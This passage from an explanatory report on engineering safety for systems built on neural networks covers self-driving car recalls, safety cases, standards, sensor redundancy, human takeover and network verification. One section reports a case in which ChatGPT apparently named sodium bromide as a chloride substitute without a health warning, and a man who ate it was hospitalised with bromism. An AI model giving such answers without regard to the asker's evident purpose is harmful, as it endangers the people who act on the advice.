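Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, and Waymo's June recall report gives no human rate for comparison. One human comparison for the police maneuver comes from Hogan, who recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he was confused when he first saw a patrol car zigzagging across a California freeway with its lights on. He slowed down and stayed behind it because he assumed the officer didn't want to race. His recollection is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it shows how a person can use general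 knowledge in a situation that no one has taught them to handle.

### Bromide instead of table salt

Car crash investigators usually have detailed logs, but a doctor treating someone who followed a chatbot's advice may not have a record of the conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

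A man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. His symptoms improved over three weeks in the hospital.

The man's doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what answer he got from ChatGPT, and they could only infer from the timing that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read in the answer that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among its suggestions. The answer included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no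 question about why they wanted to know. This test makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show what answer he got.

Bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question and might well earn a point on an exam, but the answer is dangerous when the person asking wants to eat the bromide. A benchmark that scores only whether the chemistry is right would not detect that danger.

The doctors consider it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. But the man was doing his own research, so the realistic alternative to ChatGPT may have been a web search. Bromide poisoning also predates chatbots. In the early 20th century, many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, which may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing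 to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

### Which step failed

The table sorts the cases by the steps between a test score and safe use. A dash means the accounts of the case identify no failure of that kind.

| Case | Situation the developers had not prepared for | Wrong assumption in the software | Human supervision | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
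| Uber | Person crossing away from a crosswalk | Earlier positions don't matter after a new label | Operator looking at her phone, few checks by Uber | – |
| Cruise | Person trapped under the car | The collision was a side impact, so the car should pull over | – | Staff did not mention the dragging |
| Waymo, school buses | – | A car waiting for a bus may be in its way | – | – |
| Waymo, freeways | Some closed ramps and lanes | Other hazards matter more than cones | – | – |
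| Bromide | Chemistry question with a dietary purpose | – | No expert checked the advice | No record of the conversation |

In the first three cases, the car had detected the person or the bus before it did the wrong thing. Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads is similar. On faster roads, its cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross but only slow down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). More accurate labels would have helped Uber's car, but they would not have corrected the rule that made Waymo's cars drive on past a school bus. Several of the faulty rules are sensible in ordinary traffic, where it is usually right to pull over after a scrape or make way for a bus, so cars that follow them would do well on a test made up of ordinary cases.

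Five cases are too few to show that most failures start in the software around the network. These cases became known through injuries, video footage and complaints from a school district. When a network fails to detect something and no harm follows, there may be nothing to investigate. The companies also supplied much of the technical explanation. The NTSB could check Uber's data on the car's movements against records from Volvo's own equipment, but a reader of Waymo's recall reports has only the company's description of what its software did.

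## Engineering arguments that a system containing a network is safe

A company that wants approval for a new car or aircraft has to argue that it will be safe enough. Engineers have long done this for brakes, reactors and flight software by working out how each part can fail and protecting the system against each failure. A neural network is hard to fit into such an argument because nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a new situation.

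In October 2025 the National Academies found that machine learning matches or beats people on many tasks, but that networks still fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. Their reasons are that training discounts rare events, and that nobody can guarantee consistent performance across all the conditions in which a system operates. They want researchers to give networks four qualities:

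- Uncertainty estimates for each input, reliable enough that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers a fallback.
- Traceability, so that engineers can connect a wrong output to the training data behind it, or to use outside the operational domain.
- Knowledge of the limits of competence, such as noticing that an X-ray shows a disease absent from the training data.
- Robustness, meaning accurate output under a known range of disturbances.

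An ordinary component has a written specification, such as "close the valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar", and an engineer can check the component against it. The Academies point out that a network's specification is its set of training examples. An engineer has nothing to check the network against for a street unlike any of those examples.

### A safety case for pedestrians at night

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes it as the approach behind the new United Nations rules for driverless cars.

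Suppose a company claims that its car, on lit city streets in dry weather at up to 35 miles an hour, will fail to stop for a pedestrian at night no more than once in 100,000 encounters. At that speed the car needs about 25 meters to stop, including half a second for the software to react. The company might divide its claim like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a person at least 30 meters away | Recorded encounters, track tests with dummies in dark clothes | Kinds of people missing from the tests |
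| The software predicts the person's path and decides to brake in time | Simulation, track tests | Unusual movements |
| The brakes stop the car | Ordinary brake tests | Worn tires |
| The car stays in its operational domain | Tests of its maps and weather sensing | Sudden rain |
| Software updates don't undo any of this | Repeating the tests after each update | Situations the tests leave out |

The claim holds only if all five sub-claims do, and the chance that it fails is at most the sum of their chances of failing. If the company divides its allowance equally, each part may fail at most once in 500,000 encounters. This is realistic for the brakes, because engineers understand the physics and have decades of records. The sub-claim about detection is the weakest. To support it, by the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 million independent encounters without a miss, with the same mix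 of people and streets as in use.

Detection alone isn't enough to make a system safe. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the woman it killed well before the impact but failed to predict her path.

### What the standards require

The four industry standards below set out how carmakers should build arguments like this one. None is a law in itself, though carmakers often write ISO 26262 into contracts with their suppliers.

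| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis of harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and how easily people can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous their work must be. |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of harm that occurs although nothing has malfunctioned, because the design was not good enough or people misused it in a foreseeable way. |
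| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for a vehicle that drives itself, covering a long list of topics. It sets no minimum test score. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety work specific to AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. |

ISO 26262 alone is a poor fit for neural networks because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. A network may miss a man in a dark coat without malfunctioning, and ISO 21448 covers that case.

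Binding rules for driverless cars are on their way. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their tests and simulations are credible, record safety data and keep monitoring the cars after release. According to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

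The regulations also require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the human average, but it is harder to check without a crash rate for competent drivers alone.

A UN official expected the rules to come into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Countries that apply the UN Regulation use it to approve vehicles, while the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley explains. The United States takes part through the second, so American manufacturers will have no new duties until the US government acts.

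Aircraft makers already need certification by law, but the rules for certifying neural networks are unfinished. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded that existing aviation standards were not adequate for certifying AI. Their joint standard for machine learning was still a draft in 2025, with publication targeted for the end of 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

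The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has issued guidance for AI that assists pilots and controllers or works alongside them, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence about the training data, robustness, human oversight and monitoring in service, in proportion to the risk. A tool needs its own qualification if staff rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work, but may not need it if somebody fully and independently checks the output. The same network could therefore need much more evidence in one workplace than in another.

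### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and it brakes if either detects somebody. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. That comfortably meets the company's limit of one in 500,000.

Suppose 1% of each sensor's failures are shared, perhaps because dirty spray covers both at once. Shared failures then occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. Separate failures coincide about once in a million (0.00099 × 0.00099). Both sensors therefore miss the same person about 11 times in a million, or one in 91,000, and the safety case fails.

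A third sensor vulnerable to the same spray would hardly help, because the 10 shared failures would remain. To meet its limit with two sensors, the company would have to cut the shared part to about 0.1%. It could hardly prove this by counting. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 camera misses, none of them shared with the lidar. Collecting that many would take about 3 million encounters, twice as many as it would need to test the whole detection system directly.

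The case that two sensors will fail independently therefore has to rest mainly on physics and design. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects the camera but not the lidar. Software is a more likely source of shared failures. If developers trained the networks that process both sensors' data on recordings from the same streets, neither network may have learned to recognize a person crawling. Networks developed separately can also share a weakness, as Go programs from different teams did.

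Braking whenever either sensor detects something also nearly doubles the false alarms, if each sensor produces them equally often and at different times. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Requiring both sensors to agree instead removes most of the false alarms but also removes the protection against misses.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A network can also pass cases to a person when it is unsure. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans with 97% accuracy and hands over those on which its confidence is lowest. The doctor who receives them is right 95% of the time. With invented but plausible figures, the results might be:

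| Scans handed over | Network's errors on the rest | Network's accuracy on the rest | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 97.0% | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 6 | 99.3% | 5 | 11 |
| 300 | 2 | 99.7% | 15 | 17 |
| 500 | 2 | 99.6% | 25 | 27 |

A network's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Cutting coverage from 100% to 90% removes most of the network's errors with little downside. Cutting it further raises the network's accuracy slightly but makes the clinic worse overall, because the doctor makes errors on scans that the network would have read correctly. In practice the doctor would get the hardest scans and might be less than 95% accurate on them, which is another reason not to hand over too many.

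The last two errors are scans on which the network is confident but wrong. Handing over half the scans doesn't catch them, and it lowers the network's accuracy on the rest, because the scans handed over were all ones it had right. If those two patients have cancer, the system will miss it despite the network's high accuracy.

Confidence scores are often too high or too low, so developers calibrate them. The National Academies describe one method, conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. In a simple version, the developer takes photographs with known labels, notes the probability that the network gave to each right label, and finds the threshold that 99% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new photograph, the set contains every label whose probability is at least that high. About 99% of such sets will contain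 the right label. A self-driving car can act on a set that contains only "pedestrian", but it should slow down if the set contains both "pedestrian" and "signpost".

This guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration. If 1% of the people on the road use wheelchairs, the right label could be missing for all of them and the 99% guarantee would still hold. The Academies therefore want calibration on cases from actual use. This is easy for some tasks. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds can check its prediction three seconds later.

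A system can also check for inputs unlike anything in the network's training data, but this check can fail too. It detects a new kind of object only if the network has learned features that distinguish that object from familiar ones. A network that recognizes people by their legs might process a woman in a long dress much as it does a post, so the check would not flag her. KataGo's estimates also gave no useful warning.

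### People as the backup

A person who has to take over from a machine must be paying attention, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and were supposed to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four during the last.

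Later experiments measured how long drivers take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator that drove itself at 70 miles an hour and asked them at unpredictable moments to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. A car covers about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds at that speed. The drivers faced no danger, so they had no reason to hurry. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, many of which included urgent hazards, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

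Even 2.7 seconds is too long for many emergencies. Uber's system recognized the danger in Tempe only 1.2 seconds before the impact, so an alarm could have helped only an operator who was already watching. Takeover times also measure when a driver first acts, and a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not yet understand what is wrong. A handover works much better for events that the car can predict, such as reaching the end of the area it has mapped.

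Improving the network can make the person supervising it a worse backup. If a car needs help once in 10,000 miles, a typical American driver has to step in about once a year, which is too rarely to stay alert or in practice. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention. EASA holds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It tells authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the system handles alerts, training and overrides. If a safety case assumes that a supervisor will catch nine errors in ten, it needs experimental evidence for that figure as well as tests of the network.

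### Proofs about networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no tester would think of. The usual aim is to prove local robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines this roughly as the network giving the same answer for every input within a fixed small distance of one whose right answer is known, where that answer is the right one.

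The basic method is to push a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two neurons, each of which replaces negative sums with zero:

*a*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*a*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

output = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>

Both inputs can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3.

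1. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −2 and 2, so *a*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 2.
2. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> also lies between −2 and 2, so *a*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This is true but doesn't settle the question. The output never actually exceeds 2, because *a*<sub>1</sub> reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then *a*<sub>2</sub> is 0. The method doesn't account for this because it treats the neurons as if both could reach their maximum at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a similar example in which the computed range is twice as wide as the true one.

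The engineer can get a tighter bound by splitting each input's range at zero, which gives four smaller boxes. Where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, *a*<sub>1</sub> is at most 2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. The other three boxes give bounds of 3, 1 and 1, so the output never exceeds 3 in any box, which completes the proof.

Halving the range of each of two inputs makes four boxes, but doing the same for 20 inputs makes more than a million, and a photograph has thousands. Modern tools therefore track how neurons depend on the same inputs, and split a problem only where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, the time they need still grows exponentially. Bounds also get looser in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges in parts of the calculation, the result hardly changed for the smallest networks but was off by up to 792 for a deeper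 one. Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that when a network steers a machine, each output affects the next input, so the bounds also loosen over time.

A yearly competition tests what current verification tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the network obeyed a rule or by finding an input that broke it. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its makers had written it in two months with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

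The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The networks for small photographs had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The vision transformers, a design common in today's best image networks, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. The Academies described verification methods as orders of magnitude behind the networks that developers use for perception, and considered it infeasible to scale existing methods to large language models. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner did so once.

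Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the network becomes less accurate. One such network in the competition got 83.5% of CIFAR-10's small photographs right, below the 94% that Karpathy reached by labeling photographs himself. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool could also prove that the answer would stay right if every color value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A companion network, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, got 57.2% right and had proofs for only 35.5%.

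Even a perfect score of this kind would not prove that a car recognizes pedestrians. Each proof starts from one photograph that the network already labels correctly, and covers only images that look almost the same. If the woman in the picture takes a step, thousands of pixels change by far more than 2 steps out of 255. A picture of a different woman, or of the same one in the rain, would differ even more. To prove that the network recognizes every pedestrian, an engineer would first need a mathematical definition of all images that contain one. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train networks from examples.

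Some researchers are trying to prove how networks behave under more realistic changes. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements, but some of these are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another uses a second network to generate road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, then checks whether the network being tested estimates that distance correctly from the image. A proof of this kind covers only the scenes that the generator can produce. The Academies consider this approach promising for changes in conditions such as weather, provided the assumptions about the environment hold.

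Proofs are more useful when a network has a few physical inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each have 300 neurons and take five numbers describing the aircraft. Engineers can state a rule for a whole range of these inputs and check exactly whether the networks follow it. The result still depends on the accuracy of the sensors that supply the five numbers.

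### A new discipline, or measured performance in a small domain

The Academies conclude that using networks safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. They argue that machine-learning researchers mostly test components in isolation, while safety engineers expect components they can interpret and trace. The proposed research agenda lists ten gaps. One proposal is to divide test collections into scenarios, each graded by the harm an error would cause. Developers would then train a network to keep the risk below a set limit however common each scenario turned out to be. That would guard against a rise in harm like the one in the worked example at the start of this report. The Academies also want independent bodies to investigate failures in use, including near misses.

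The alternative is to treat the network as a black box, restrict where the system works, and measure how often the whole system causes harm there. Doctors similarly prescribed many drugs on the basis of trials before anybody knew how the drugs worked. O'Brien and colleagues offer some support for this approach. In their example, a car tested in Palo Alto will operate in Seattle, and weather records can supply Seattle's mix of conditions before the car arrives. They also used the collisions found in their tests of a simulated robot to design a separate safety function, which in one example reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700 while the robot still had a high chance of success.

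Waymo's record is the best evidence for relying on measurement. Researchers have not solved traceability or proved that any network recognizes pedestrians, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Anyone who insists on a new discipline before release has to justify the injuries that waiting would have allowed.

Waymo could not measure its crash rate before it had put cars on the road, so for the first miles it had to rely on engineering and on people in the driver's seat. Its low average crash rate also failed to predict the trouble its cars had with school buses and closed freeway lanes. A safety case that covered updates and construction zones would at least have required someone to look for such faults.

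Measurement can be enough to show that a system is safe when failures are common enough to count and mild enough for society to tolerate while they are counted. Examples are injury crashes in a slowly growing fleet of taxis and reading errors in a clinic where a second doctor checks the scans. Measurement is not enough for a flight control system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. The argument for its safety has to rest on a design in which the network can fail without bringing down the aircraft, for example because a simpler program limits what the network can do.
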